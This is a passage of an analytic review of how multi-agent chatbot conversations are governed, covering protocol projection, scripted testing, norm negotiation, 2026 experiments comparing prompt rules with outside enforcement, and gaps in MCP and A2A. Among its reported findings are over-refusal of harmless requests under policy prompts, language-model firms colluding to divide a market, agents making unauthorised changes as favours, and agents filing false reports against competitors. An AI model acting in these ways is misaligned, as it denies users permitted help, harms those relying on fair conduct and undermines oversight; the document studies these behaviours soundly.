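Earlier projection algorithms sometimes rejected protocols that could be split correctly. Stutz and D'Osualdo prove that, for a large class of protocols they call *tame*, their algorithm finds a correct split whenever one exists, so a rejection means the fault is in the protocol itself. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the protocol, although its running time may grow much faster.

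The main condition for being tame is that wherever the conversation can branch, a single participant chooses the branch and sends a different message for each one. Stutz and D'Osualdo prove that without this condition, no algorithm can determine for every protocol whether it can be split.

The CR rules don't meet it. While the hotel bot owes a reply, the user may also write, and after an unaddressed question any bot may answer first. This is harmless as long as a hub decides. If two rival banks wanted to run a chat without a hub, they would have to restructure it, for example by having each expert in turn send the adviser either an offer or a pass and letting the adviser choose.

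The guarantees also depend on channels that lose no messages and keep them in order. The protocols consist only of sending and receiving events, so they can't express a deadline of, say, two minutes. They also don't ensure fairness in endless conversations, where one participant might keep writing forever while another never reads.

### Simulated users with a script

Proofs about rules don't cover the software that runs them. SABIA, the framework behind CognIA, includes a tool that tests the running system. Developers give it a set of dialogues, each listing user utterances, the expected replies and the bot that should send each reply. When the user asks "what is cdb?" (a certificate of deposit), for example, the adviser should pass the question to the certificate expert, which should reply with a definition.

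The tool simulates a user. It sends an utterance, waits for the expected replies and records response times and memory, processor and network use. If a reply doesn't arrive within the time limit, the tool reports an error and stops. Developers had to pass these tests before deploying any code change.

De Bayser and colleagues used this tool for CognIA's timing tests and repeated each test until the standard deviation of the results was below 1%. With one simulated user and two dialogues, the bots gave all the expected answers within the 30-second limit.

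With eight simulated users at once, the certificate expert's definition took about 5 times as long as with one user, while the adviser's conclusions took 7.3 times as long on average and 11.4 times as long in the worst case. Eight users queuing for the same server should not, by itself, have slowed any reply by much more than a factor of eight. Something else probably added to the delay, perhaps competition for memory or a slow outside service, but the published figures don't show what it was.

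The tool has a serious gap as a test of turn-taking. It checks that the expected replies arrive, but its description includes no check that other bots stay silent, so a bot that interrupted after every message might pass. The printed dialogue also has only one human participant, so it doesn't test the case that motivated the design, in which the adviser waits while a couple talk to each other.

Scripts also cover very few conversations. If a user could choose among ten utterances at each of ten turns, there would be ten billion possible dialogues, and the team tested two. A model checker covers all of them, but only in a simplified model of the system. The two methods work well together because a developer can turn the model checker's counterexample into a script and check whether the real system fails too. For bots that run on language models, the testing tool would also need to recognise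 correct replies with unexpected wording.

### When the parties want different rules

A rule set can pass every test and still be unacceptable to some of the people it governs, because they may want different rules without any of them making a mistake that a checker could find. For example, the savings bank may want experts to be free to interrupt with corrections, while its rival wants them to stay silent.

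Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues (2021), in *Nova*, treat such disagreements as negotiations. In their example, a government agency wants access to patients' records for national security, and a hospital wants to protect privacy. An offer is a set of norms, each with a type, two parties, a condition and an outcome. The parties can change any of these, and a short negotiation goes like this:

1. The agency asks for authorisation to access records without conditions.
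2. The hospital proposes a prohibition instead.
3. The agency asks for authorisation again, but only when there is a national security case.
4. The hospital accepts the condition but limits access to a single government officer.

Nova's software agent scores each change by the values it promotes or harms. Suppose the hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.7 and security 0.3. Limiting access to one officer then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for the hospital, and −0.4 for an agency with the opposite weights. The agent opens with the offers it likes best and concedes more as the deadline approaches. (The printed formula does the reverse unless its "current time" means the time remaining.)

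An authorisation in Nova is stronger than a permission in the CR rules because it makes the party that grants it accountable. If the hospital authorises access and the officer can't get the records, the hospital has violated the norm. In the investment chat, an expert authorised to correct its figures could complain if the filter blocked the correction.

Sixteen computer science students played the agency, each negotiating against both Nova's agent and a simpler one that conceded one step at a time. Seven had instructions to obtain unrestricted access, and nine could settle for less. In both groups, the two sides' combined satisfaction averaged 0.50 for agreements with Nova's agent, compared with 0.28 and 0.33 for the simpler agent. Three students in each group reached no agreement with the simpler agent.

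These differences are large, but in a sample this small, neither they nor the difference in speed is statistically significant. Three of the ten comparisons were significant, all in the group that could compromise. Those students rated their agreements with Nova higher and found its agent more collaborative and easier to understand. The students were also following assigned preferences, so the study is weak evidence of how a real hospital and agency would bargain.

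Negotiation also serves only those who take part. Two banks could agree on rules that suit them both while the couple, whose money is at stake, have no say. Nova's agents also score offers by values, not by whether the norms conflict, so a compromise that satisfies everyone could still contain a conflict like the one in CR-A2.

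## Does governing a conversation improve its results?

Rules can be consistent, well tested and acceptable to everyone without helping the people in the conversation. In the investment chat, the result that matters is whether the couple choose a suitable investment. Researchers have made three comparisons that bear on this, and they are easy to confuse:

- **Governed or ungoverned:** the same bots talk with the governance service switched on or off.
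- **One bot or a team:** users see a single adviser or several separate experts.
- **Enforced or prompted:** a service outside the bots enforces the rules, or the rules are only in the bots' prompts.

### One adviser or four

The studies with human participants compare a single bot with a team of bots. Pinhanez and colleagues ran two of them on *finch*, the investment chat that used IBM's Ravel platform. In the first, participants imagined that they had won a month's salary and would not need the money for two years. They chatted online with either a single adviser or a team, assigned at random, then named the investment they would choose and rated the system. Of the 99 participants, 69 finished, 33 with the single adviser and 36 with the team.

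The two versions produced similar results. When the system recommended an investment, 82% of the single-adviser group and 86% of the team group agreed with it. None of the ten ratings, on matters such as knowledge and trust, differed significantly between the groups. But the groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only differences of about a third of the participants or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either version.

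The two groups did ask different questions. On average, 47% of a participant's messages to the team were about the three investments the bots covered, compared with 36% for the single adviser. Pinhanez and colleagues suggest that seeing three experts helped people understand what the system could do. One participant in the second study gave the three bots as the reason for not asking about other investments. The statistical evidence is thin, however, because it comes from 41 conversations and a one-sided test in the direction the graphs had already suggested. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.09, which is not significant by the usual standard.

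In the second study, 16 people tried both versions in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Twelve said they would recommend the single adviser to a friend, often because it was simpler and more direct. With the team, participants had to decide which bot to ask and sometimes type its name.

The two versions of *finch* differed only in the names and colours on the speech bubbles, so the studies tested how people react to the way a team is presented. They did not test whether governance helps, which would have required giving some participants a version of *finch* without Ravel's rules, in which all four bots might answer at once.

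In *Single or Multiple Conversational Agents*, Chaves and Gerosa found that users were more confused with several bots than with one, in a study that used hidden human operators instead of real chatbots. Pinhanez and colleagues think Ravel's rules made conversation with *finch* flow more easily, but their questionnaire did not cover confusion, so it cannot show whether the rules prevented it. They also warn that both versions of *finch* often failed to understand users, which could have hidden any extra difficulty of dealing with a team.

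### Steering a sales conversation

Experiments from 2026 compare governed with ungoverned conversations, but they use language models instead of people. "Governance" also means quite different things across these experiments.

For Liss, Desmond and Gil Gallego (2026), in *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes*, it means steering. They simulated 60,425 visits to a retirement-planning website. One language model played a visitor with one of six personalities, and another played a chatbot that tried to get the visitor to contact a human adviser. The governance layer had three parts:

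- A selector chose one of four sales approaches, such as offering an appointment or showing figures.
- A tracker estimated what the visitor wanted.
- A controller set limits on the visitor's "resistance", a score that the visitor model reported at every turn.

The comparison was with a chatbot that had only a system prompt. The governed chatbot succeeded with 78.1% of visitors and the prompted one with 46.1%, a large difference that varied greatly between visitors:

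| Simulated visitor | Prompt only | Governed |
|---|---|---|
| Young and impatient | 0.6% | 69.3% |
| Sceptical about fees | 1.0% | 63.8% |
| Three other personalities | Over 90% each | 0.1 to 3.9 points higher |
| Bereaved | 90.1% | 65.6% |

Nearly all the gain comes from two kinds of visitor, and governance made results worse with bereaved visitors. Liss and colleagues explain that the prompted chatbot naturally offered bereaved visitors human contact, while the governed one imposed a sales strategy when empathy would have been enough.

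The controller restricts a score used to measure success. A visit counts as a success only if the visitor chooses to contact an adviser and ends with a resistance score below 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. While resistance is falling, the controller prevents the visitor model from reporting a higher score, even if the chatbot's next message is clumsy. Likewise, a rising score cannot fall. Human visitors would have no such limits. The selector was also trained to predict which approach would work on which visitor, so the experiment partly compares a trained sales system with an untrained one.

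Liss and colleagues attribute 97% of the "between-factor" variance in outcomes to the choice of governing policy. That calculation compares the policy with only one other factor, the model of how resistance changes. It leaves out the visitor's personality, even though the prompted chatbot's success rate ranged from 0.6% to over 90% depending on personality.

The sample transcripts are a poor guide to the results. In one, the governed chatbot talks to the visitor who is sceptical about fees, and the paper labels the outcome a conversion. But the visitor chooses a list of questions to ask rather than contact with an adviser, so the visit would count as a failure under the headline measure.

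Success here also means success for the firm, so a visitor who came for a retirement calculator and found it would count as a failure too. A couple choosing between savings and a certificate might reasonably want a service that protects them from such steering.

### Filtering out manipulation

De Curtò, de Zarzà and Calafate (2026), in *Ethical Coordination of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, use governance to mean filtering. They simulated a network of 30 agents that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbours, at some risk of being exploited. Every five rounds, a coordinator sends a persuasive message to a fifth of them. The software picks each message from several candidates, some of which the researchers deliberately made manipulative. It does so in one of three ways:

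- **Governed:** it rejects candidates that are exaggerated, misleading, frightening or too intense, then weighs the expected effect of the rest against their risks.
- **Naive:** it applies the same bans, then picks the most intense message left.
- **Unconstrained:** it picks whichever message promises the most effect.

| Average over the last 20 rounds | Governed | Naive | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
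| Cooperation rate | 0.300 | 0.297 | 0.277 |
| Rate at which messages backfired | 0.317 | 0.292 | 0.433 |
| Ethical Cooperation Score | 0.176 | 0.169 | 0 |

The last row looks decisive, but it follows from how de Curtò and colleagues define the score:

```
score = cooperation × autonomy × integrity × fairness
```

A misleading message sets integrity to zero, and with it the whole score. The filter forbids misleading messages, so only the unconstrained agents can get that zero, and they get it whenever the software picks a misleading message. When de Curtò and colleagues rescored five runs without integrity, the governed agents scored 0.012 lower than the unconstrained ones. They reply that leaving out honesty is a moral choice, which is fair, and a designer may want honest messages for their own sake. But the experiment doesn't show that honest messages improve cooperation. The cooperation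 rates over the five runs were 0.275 and 0.257, a difference well within the range of chance.

The backfire rate is more informative because the filter's rules don't determine it directly. Over the five runs it was 0.309 with governance and 0.605 without, which suggests that the agents reacted against manipulation. But even this difference was not significant after correcting for testing several measures.

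The filter can also reduce cooperation. In a variant with simpler agents that could not recognise manipulation, 92% cooperated without the filter and 73% with it, because the filter removed the manipulation that had led some of them to cooperate.

Johnson (2026), in *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems*, acknowledges the same kind of circularity. The system notifies agents of new documents and checks each notification against data-handling policies. Without the check, it sent 158 notifications, of which 78 broke a policy. With the check, it sent only the other 80. Johnson points out that a deterministic filter should do this, so the result confirms that the software works as specified. The test did not measure whether the agents did better work with the filtered notifications.

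### The same rules in a prompt

Three experiments from 2026 give figures for both rules in a bot's prompt and enforcement from outside the bot. These can help a builder who already uses prompt rules judge what outside enforcement adds.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested an airline customer service agent on 50 tasks with a simulated customer. The agent always had the airline's policy in its prompt. In the enforced version, four *gates* also checked each proposed change to a booking. A gate is a small program that reads the database and rejects any change that breaks a rule, such as cancelling a ticket that isn't eligible for cancellation.

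*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) measured how often an agent broke policy in "threat episodes". It compared an agent that had the policy in its prompt with a separate guard model trained to judge proposed actions.

In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), governance means sanctioning. Two language models ran competing firms and chose how much of two products to make. They could earn more by quietly dividing the market. In one condition, the prompt forbade this. In another, software monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Each condition had 90 runs.

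| Experiment | Measure | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed correctly | Not tested | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed correctly | Not tested | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| *AgentPolicyForge*, Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent | Threat episodes with a violation | 98.5% | 14.8% | 8.2% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, six pairings of models | Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

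The airline experiment is the best evidence that enforcement can improve a result, because the benchmark's own evaluator scored the tasks by checking the final state of the database. The evaluator reflects the same airline policy as the gates, but to pass, the agent must complete the task properly as well as avoid forbidden changes. A second batch with three times as many attempts gave almost the same improvement for GPT-4o mini, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it would complete five times out of five rising from 8% to 26%.

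Enforcement helped most when the customer lied. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate checked the database and did not rely on the customer's claims. Agents with gates handled the task correctly in all 16 attempts, while those without gates did so at most once.

Reddy and colleagues acknowledge limits to their result. They wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks, and did not try a more forceful prompt. Each rejection came with a reason, which may account for some of the improvement. The GPT-5.2 result comes from a single batch and could be close to zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 20.8 points). Both models are well behind the best current ones, which probably break fewer rules to begin with.

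In *AgentPolicyForge*, the prompt lowered the violation rate by about 84 percentage points, and the trained guard's rate was less than 7 points lower still. The two rates are not exactly comparable, because the guard judged fixed proposals while the prompted agent could change its plan.

The market experiment had nearly the opposite result. On a collusion scale from 0 to 4, the average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the prompt and 1.82 with sanctions. Sanctions lowered collusion by about 1.2 standard deviations compared with the prompt, while the prompt lowered it by less than 0.1 standard deviations compared with no rules. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion rose from 2.93 without rules to 3.60 with the prompt.

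However, the software imposed sanctions for the same things the scale measures, mainly how far one firm dominated a product and how far each firm specialised. Firms could lower their score by learning to avoid those patterns, whether or not they competed more in other ways. They also received a notice each round about their status and possible penalties, so the condition added information as well as enforcement. The firms sent each other no messages, only production figures, so the experiment only loosely resembles a group chat.

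### Why prompts work in some cases and fail in others

Part of the explanation may be whether an agent gains from breaking the rule. The firms had instructions to make a profit, and collusion was profitable. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that had no such motive but changed resources without authorisation as favours to each other. A prompt telling them to change only what their own task required ended the favours, and the agents still completed all their tasks. A different prompt told them to send requests only through an administrator, which stopped direct requests but also suppressed cooperation. For these agents, choosing the right rule mattered more than having a way to enforce it.

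Motive can't be the whole explanation. *SOCpilot* (2026) ran two models 200 times each with and without the same policy for responding to security incidents. With the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.2 broke the rules slightly less often, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke them far more often. The effect sizes (Cohen's *h*) were about 0.14 and 1.12. If a model broke the rules in 10% of runs without the policy, effects of these sizes would lower that rate to about 6% and raise it to about 60%. Deterministic enforcement reduced violations without leaving more of the work undone.

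A prompted agent may also lack the facts it needs to follow a rule. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), adding an organisation's rules to the prompt cut violations in risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7%. The agents could see the rules but not the details about people and documents that determined when a rule applied. An outside checker with access to those details has information that better instructions can't give the agent. The governance service in the investment chat has a similar advantage if it stores the couple's agreement, the experts' earlier figures and any unanswered requests, because a bot may have lost track of them.

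### What enforcement costs

Delay seems to be the smallest drawback. De Curtò and colleagues' filter takes less than a microsecond, and Johnson's matching and policy check take a few milliseconds. But both read labels that are already attached to the data. In de Curtò and colleagues' experiment, a manipulative message arrives with a field that marks it as misleading. A service for ordinary chat would first have to determine from the wording whether a message is misleading.

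Blocking correct messages is a more serious problem, and how often it happens depends heavily on the individual rule. In an audit, the airline's cancellation gate rejected 161 changes, all of them rightly. The baggage gate rejected 42 changes, 40 of which the correct solution required. A designer who saw only that the gates raised the overall success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% might keep the baggage gate, although removing it would have improved the result.

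Putting a policy in an agent's prompt can also make the agent refuse too much. In *AgentPolicyForge*, the agent with the policy in its prompt refused 8.8% of harmless requests, while the trained guard outside the agent blocked slightly fewer, 7.5%.

The harm from a wrongly blocked message also depends on what the agent does next. *AgentLTL* (2026), which blocks a forbidden action and warns the agent, reports that models repeated the action after about 4% of warnings for the worst type of rule and roughly 1% or less for the others reported. That is encouraging for rules that agents can satisfy in another way. But in one airline task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted solution. A bot that gives up too easily would also be a problem in a chat, because an expert whose correction was wrongly blocked might drop it.

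Enforcement can also duplicate rules that already work. In an online shop where the ordering system itself refused forbidden changes, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8% when enforcement gates were added. The drop could have been due to chance, but an error in one gate had blocked valid second attempts.

Sanctions add the risk of false accusations. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other for breaking rules and removed any agent that was reported. In two of their three simulated environments, this policy removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators, because some agents filed false reports against competitors. Their best alternative tracked how reliable each agent had been and increased the penalties for repeated misbehaviour. It removed half as many compliant agents while removing the same share of violators.

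Lost flexibility is the hardest drawback of governance to measure because it appears only in cases that the designer did not foresee. For example, governance raised the average success rate by 32 points but made conversations with the bereaved visitors worse, which was visible only in the breakdown by personality.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies the rules of a group chat and measures what its human members gain. The *finch* studies had real users but used the same rules in both versions. The 2026 experiments varied the rules but used simulated users, and most concerned sales pitches, bookings or markets rather than who may speak in a group. IBM's 2020 travel experiment tested turn-taking rules, but it measured whether the service let the right replies through, not whether travellers made better bookings.

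The investment chat would suit such an experiment well. Researchers could randomly assign people to three versions with the same bots and the same expertise:

1. The bots have no turn-taking rules.
2. Each bot has the rules in its prompt.
3. Each bot has the rules in its prompt, and a governance service enforces them.

Comparing the first two versions would show what the rules contribute, and comparing the last two would show what enforcement adds. The measure of success should be defined without reference to the rules. Researchers could check whether participants chose the investment that paid most for their sum and period, how long they took, and whether they could explain their choice. They could also have one expert make a mistake and try to correct it, to see how often a rule against interruptions costs people money.

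The groups would have to be much larger than those in the *finch* studies. If 80% of people chose well without enforcement and 90% with it, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

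## Do current agent protocols support interaction norms?

Two rival banks that wanted to put their bots in one investment chat today would probably use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Both have rules about the form of messages, and A2A also has several about their order. Neither has rules about who may speak in a group, because every message goes from one client to one server or back.

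### What a message contains

MCP connects an agent to tools and data, while A2A lets one agent give another a job without knowing how the other works inside. In the investment chat, the adviser could send its request to the savings expert through A2A, and the savings expert could look up the interest rate through MCP. In simplified form, the two messages look like this:

```
MCP request
  id:         2
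  method:     tools/call
  params:     name: get_rate, arguments: {product: savings}
              _meta: protocol version, client capabilities, client name

A2A message
  messageId:  m-17
  contextId:  couple-42
  role:       ROLE_USER
  parts:      text: "Can you simulate R$35,000 over two years?"
```

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the client's name in a request is optional, and the protocol does not verify it. The protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises developers not to rely on the name for security decisions, so a norm about experts needs other proof of who is calling.

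In the A2A message, the sender is a bot but its role is "user". The A2A specification defines only two roles, "user" for the side that requests work and "agent" for the side that does it, so the role field can't distinguish an expert from a mediator. A2A also has no field for the speech act, so a governance service would have to infer from the text that "Can you simulate" is a request, as it would in an ordinary chat.

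Since July 2026, MCP has been *stateless*, meaning that each request must contain everything the server needs to process it. If a job needs memory, the server issues an identifier that the client sends back with each later request. Any copy of a server can now handle any request, which matters for software with close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The same release puts the name of the tool in the header of each web request. A *gateway*, a program that sits between client and server, can therefore allow or refuse the call without reading the rest of the request. This suits a rule such as "only experts may use the rate table". To enforce "an expert may answer only after the adviser has asked", however, the gateway would have to keep its own record of the conversation.

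A2A keeps a fuller record. Each job is a *task* with an identifier, a state and a message history. But the agent doing the work decides which messages to save, so an auditor would need a separate log.

### The order that A2A enforces

An A2A task moves between states, much as a conversation does under IBM's conversation-rule language. Four of the nine states mean the task has ended, and a client that writes to an ended task gets an error. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), an agent that streams its reply must also send either a single message or a task followed by updates. Earlier server software accepted a mixture of the two, but the current version raises an error.

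These are real interaction rules, and software enforces them by regimentation. They govern something different from IBM's basic rules for the travel chats, though:

| | A2A's task rules | IBM's CR-A rules |
|---|---|---|
| What a state describes | The progress of one job | Who may write next |
| What the rules distinguish | Client and server | User and bots, mentions, the last sender |
| What a forbidden message leads to | A named error | The service withholds the message |
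| Who can change the rules | The protocol's maintainers, or the author of an extension | The designer of the chat |

With A2A, the adviser would open a separate task with each expert instead of holding a group conversation. The experts would never receive each other's messages, so they couldn't set off an endless series of replies.

This can make it hard for an expert to correct a mistake. Suppose the certificate expert finishes its task and then notices that its estimate was wrong. The task accepts no more messages, and its update stream has closed. The expert can send the correction only if the adviser asks again or also runs an A2A server that the expert can contact. The effect resembles a ban on interruptions, though nobody chose that rule for the chat.

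Some frameworks for building teams of agents do have group chats. In Microsoft's AutoGen, a manager picks the next speaker. Developers can choose a fixed order or let a language model decide, and version 0.2 also accepts a table of which agents may speak after which others. The manager calls on one agent at a time, so two bots can't answer at once. IBM's service instead lets every bot try to answer and then refuses some of them.

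The table alone is weaker than the CR rules. It depends only on who spoke last, so it can't express CR-A2, under which a mention determines who replies. It also needs an entry for each permitted pair of speakers. A developer can supply a function that handles mentions, but the rule is then program code again.

### Six missing dimensions

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for a broader kind of governance. They asked whether protocols let a group of agents make decisions together, and drew up six requirements from organisational theory, multi-agent research and business regulation:

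- **Membership:** admitting and removing participants and giving them roles.
- **Deliberation:** structured argument, including turn-taking and challenges.
- **Voting:** combining preferences, with quorums and rounds.
- **Dissent:** keeping minority views in the record of a decision.
- **Human escalation:** conditions for passing a decision to a person.
- **Audit:** a log that reveals tampering and allows someone to reconstruct the decision.

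One review rated five protocols on each requirement, using their specifications as of June 2026. Full support earned two points, partial support one and no support zero. MCP and A2A each scored 1 out of 12. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) scored 2, as did ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. The Agent Network Protocol, which routes messages, scored 0. No protocol fully supported any requirement, and none supported voting, dissent or human escalation even partially.

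The scores are low partly because the protocols were built for other purposes. MCP, for example, was not designed for holding votes. Some of the ratings are also out of date or need checking. MCP got its only point for audit partly because its sessions kept track of a connection, but the July release removed sessions.

ACP's score depends on Kang and Diponegoro's description of it as having explicit speech acts such as propose, accept, reject and counter. Their only reference for this is a code repository. According to Ghumare, ACP merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A's message format has no field for speech acts. If ACP had such a field, A2A did not keep it.

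For interaction norms, the main gap is in the six requirements themselves. None of them covers whether a protocol can express an obligation to answer or a ban on speaking. Kang and Diponegoro treat norm enforcement as part of deliberation and voting, because they hold that a community enforces norms by deliberating. But agents can still interrupt after a vote to ban interruptions, so some component has to check each message.

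### Carrying a message and checking it

Kang and Diponegoro illustrate the gap with five agents that must decide whether a proposed system design meets compliance requirements. They write out the messages such a decision would need, roughly as follows:

1. A moderator admits a security reviewer in the role of sceptic.
2. The reviewer challenges the claim that the design complies, because there is no evidence that it encrypts stored data.
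3. A compliance officer casts a vote of −0.6, which stays sealed until everyone has voted.
4. The record keeps the reviewer's dissent, at −0.8, with its reasons.
5. If average confidence is below 0.6, the decision goes to a human vice-president.
6. Each event enters a log in which every entry contains a code calculated from the one before.

They argue that current protocols can transport such messages as opaque content but cannot "interpret, validate, or enforce" what they mean. The distinction is sound, but "opaque" is too strong for A2A. An A2A message can contain structured data as well as text, and anyone can define an *extension* that adds requirements. For example, the project's guide describes an extension that makes messages follow a fixed *schema*, which specifies the fields a message must have.

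The sealed vote shows how far this goes. Each check on it needs something different:

| Check on the vote | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| The position is a number on the agreed scale | A schema |
| The group has admitted the voter | The list of members |
| The officer has not already voted in this round | A record of earlier votes |
| Nobody reads the vote too early | Control over delivery, or encryption |

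An extension can supply the schema and define the messages from which software could build the list and the record. A program must still store the votes, apply the rules and withhold sealed votes. That would be true even if A2A itself included the voting messages, so adding them to the protocol would make checkers easier to share but wouldn't replace them.

In A2A, an agent can mark an extension as required, which means clients must understand and comply with it. The reference for A2A's Go library on pkg.go.dev lists an error for clients that don't declare support. A client that declares support and then ignores the requirements would not trigger this error.

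The log in the example authenticates entries with an HMAC, a code that depends on a shared secret key. Anyone who can verify an entry can therefore also forge one, so two rival banks would need digital signatures instead.

Kang and Diponegoro report that nobody had proposed a governance extension for A2A. That may be right by their six requirements, but AP2's *a2a extension*, which covers payments, comes close to containing interaction norms. It requires a merchant's agent to produce a formal description of the shopping cart before requesting payment, and it attaches this duty to a role that A2A itself lacks. A shopper's message can also specify whether the user has to confirm the cart, whether the purchase must be refundable, and when the authority to buy expires. Software can check those fields exactly, but not the field that describes what the user wants to buy, which in the published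 example is "some cool red shoes in my size".

### Rules in prompts and project files

Most rules for language-model agents are in their prompts. Hassan Nejad (2026), in *Towards an Ontology of Normative Role Design for LLM Agent Interactions*, a master's thesis, treats these prompts as normative documents. Starting from 724 papers, Hassan Nejad selected 38 studies of interacting language-model agents and identified 93 role designs in them. Each design got a point for each of five features:

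- It refers to other agents.
- It prescribes how to behave.
- The agent could violate it.
- It makes behaviour depend on what others do.
- It attaches social consequences to behaviour.

Only 20 designs counted as fully normative, while 63 were partial and 10 merely functional. Designers most often left out the condition and the consequence. For example, a designer might prompt an agent to cooperate without explaining what to do if the others don't, or what happens if it refuses. Notations for interaction norms start from these two parts, since a norm has a triggering event and sometimes a sanction.

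Hassan Nejad points out that a prompt is neither regimentation nor enforcement. The model can always break a rule in its prompt, and usually no program responds when it does. Prompts can still have large effects. In one of the coded studies, agents sharing a limited resource used it up under a basic prompt but conserved it when instructed to ask what would happen if everyone did the same.

In 42 of the 93 designs, at least one agent failed to behave as its role required. Some agents cooperated despite prompts to compete. In three designs, the same instruction worked differently in different languages, which could matter in a Portuguese chat among bots with English prompts. The failure rate was 35% for fully normative designs and 48% for partial ones, but the first group had only 20 designs, so the difference could easily be chance. The studies were research simulations, many of them games,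 so the figures are a poor guide to commercial systems.

Developers also put rules in project files such as AGENTS.md, a text file that lists a software project's conventions, limits and approval policies for coding agents. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AGENTS.md as a lightweight layer of governance. The file separates the rules from the agents, since any agent working on the project can read it and the project's owner can change it without changing the agents. But it has no enforcement mechanism.

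### Products and proposals

Several remedies would add enforcement, and they are at very different stages:

| Remedy | Status in late 2026 | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Gateways around existing protocols | Commercial products | Access rules and required extensions |
| Kang and Diponegoro's governance layer | A list of requirements | Nothing yet |
| Institutional contracts between agents | A design with a worked example | In principle, norms, deadlines and checks on results |
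| Norms published on the web | A research proposal from 2023 | Depends on the design |
| Declarative protocols | Research software | Which messages an agent may send, given what it knows |

Gateways are the closest thing to a governance service that companies can use now. Affinidi's *Protocol extension elements* documents a gateway that rejects any A2A request lacking a required extension, before it checks other policies. The gateway can also remove an extension from a message or reject messages that contain it. Kang and Diponegoro describe a larger product, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which combines a register of agents with an audit log and access rules written in Cedar, a separate policy language.

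Such products separate written rules from the program that applies them, as Minsky proposed. But the rules mostly concern access, so they cover permissions and prohibitions but not an expert's obligation to answer. Xiong and colleagues call MCP a necessary layer for connecting systems but not enough to govern them, and recommend controls in the software that hosts the agent.

**Institutional contracts** go much further. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that agents today plan their work, do it and judge the result themselves. The proposed system divides these powers among blockchain contracts that define the job and its norms, agents that do the work inside protected hardware, and an independent body that verifies the result before its release.

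Ruan has a good argument for binding every agent to the rules. Careful agents are slower and more expensive, so they lose business to careless ones unless the system imposes the same delay and expense on all of them. A savings bot that waits its turn is at a similar disadvantage if its competitor doesn't wait.

Some answers are hard to verify. A contract could easily check that the savings expert answered within two minutes, but the verifier would need the bank's formula to check the figure of R$38,000. Ruan illustrates the system with a design for cross-border financial settlement, which is not a test of it. The paper also comes from a foundation whose system depends on its own digital token, so it is not disinterested.

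**Norms on the web** would let agents look up the current rules as a browser looks up a page. Charpenay and colleagues compare four ways to build the institution that publishes them:

- A *read-only server* publishes the norms. It can change them at any time but can't punish anyone.
- A *read-write server* also issues certificates. If agents need a new one for each decision, it can refuse an agent that has broken a rule.
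- A *proxy* passes on all messages, so it sees whole negotiations and can intervene in them.
- An *agent* represents the institution as one more participant. Others can question its decisions, but its power depends on their cooperation.

AGENTS.md resembles the read-only server, and IBM's hub resembles the proxy. Charpenay and colleagues note that a proxy can later direct agents to a separate server, whereas agents that talk to each other directly would need re-engineering to use a proxy. A designer who is unsure should therefore probably start with the proxy.

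Their proxy can also punish an agent by turning its acceptance of an offer into a rejection. That seems unwise in a chat about money, because the agent learns of the change only from the other side's reply, and a customer could meanwhile believe that an investment had gone through. It would be safer for the proxy to refuse the message and give a reason.

In a one-slide comparison, Chopra describes current agent systems as "conceptually single agent", with one component orchestrating the rest through ambiguous natural language. Chopra's alternative is **declarative protocols**, which would formally describe the interaction and leave each agent free to act within it.

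The criticism fits a system in which an adviser gives orders to experts through A2A. It is less fair to A2A as a whole. Chopra contrasts "heterogeneous agents" with "LLM agents" and seems to exclude A2A from the first group, although A2A exists to connect agents from different builders. The slide gives no argument for the criticism, so the support for it has to come from the work on information protocols.

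### The case for plain instructions

A good objection to all these proposals is that natural language is easier to write and adapts better. To add a museum bot to the travel chats, a developer needs another norm and another transition in IBM's notation, but perhaps only a sentence in a prompt. The instruction "Leave the couple alone until they have agreed" also covers the husband's "yes", a thumbs-up and wordings that nobody foresaw. The parties don't have to agree on a schema first.

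The saving is greatest when one team controls every agent. Two banks would each have to add the sentence, and neither could confirm that the other had done so, because A2A deliberately lets agents hide their prompts and plans. Xiong and colleagues say this helps companies protect their systems, but warn that it makes behaviour harder to verify and liability harder to assign. Experiments have found that prompted rules work well in some settings and hardly at all in others.

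Plain instructions also cost more to run, because a model has to process them every time it acts, while a program that checks a role and a deadline costs almost nothing. They are therefore least attractive for simple rules that apply to thousands of messages.

The two banks could build part of a governed chat from existing components. They could define an A2A extension with fields for the sender's role, the speech act and any figure that a message corrects, and mark it as required. They could then send all messages through a third-party gateway. Each bank could keep its own prompts for everything else. The banks would still have to agree on who operates the gateway and write the program that records the conversation and applies the norms to it.
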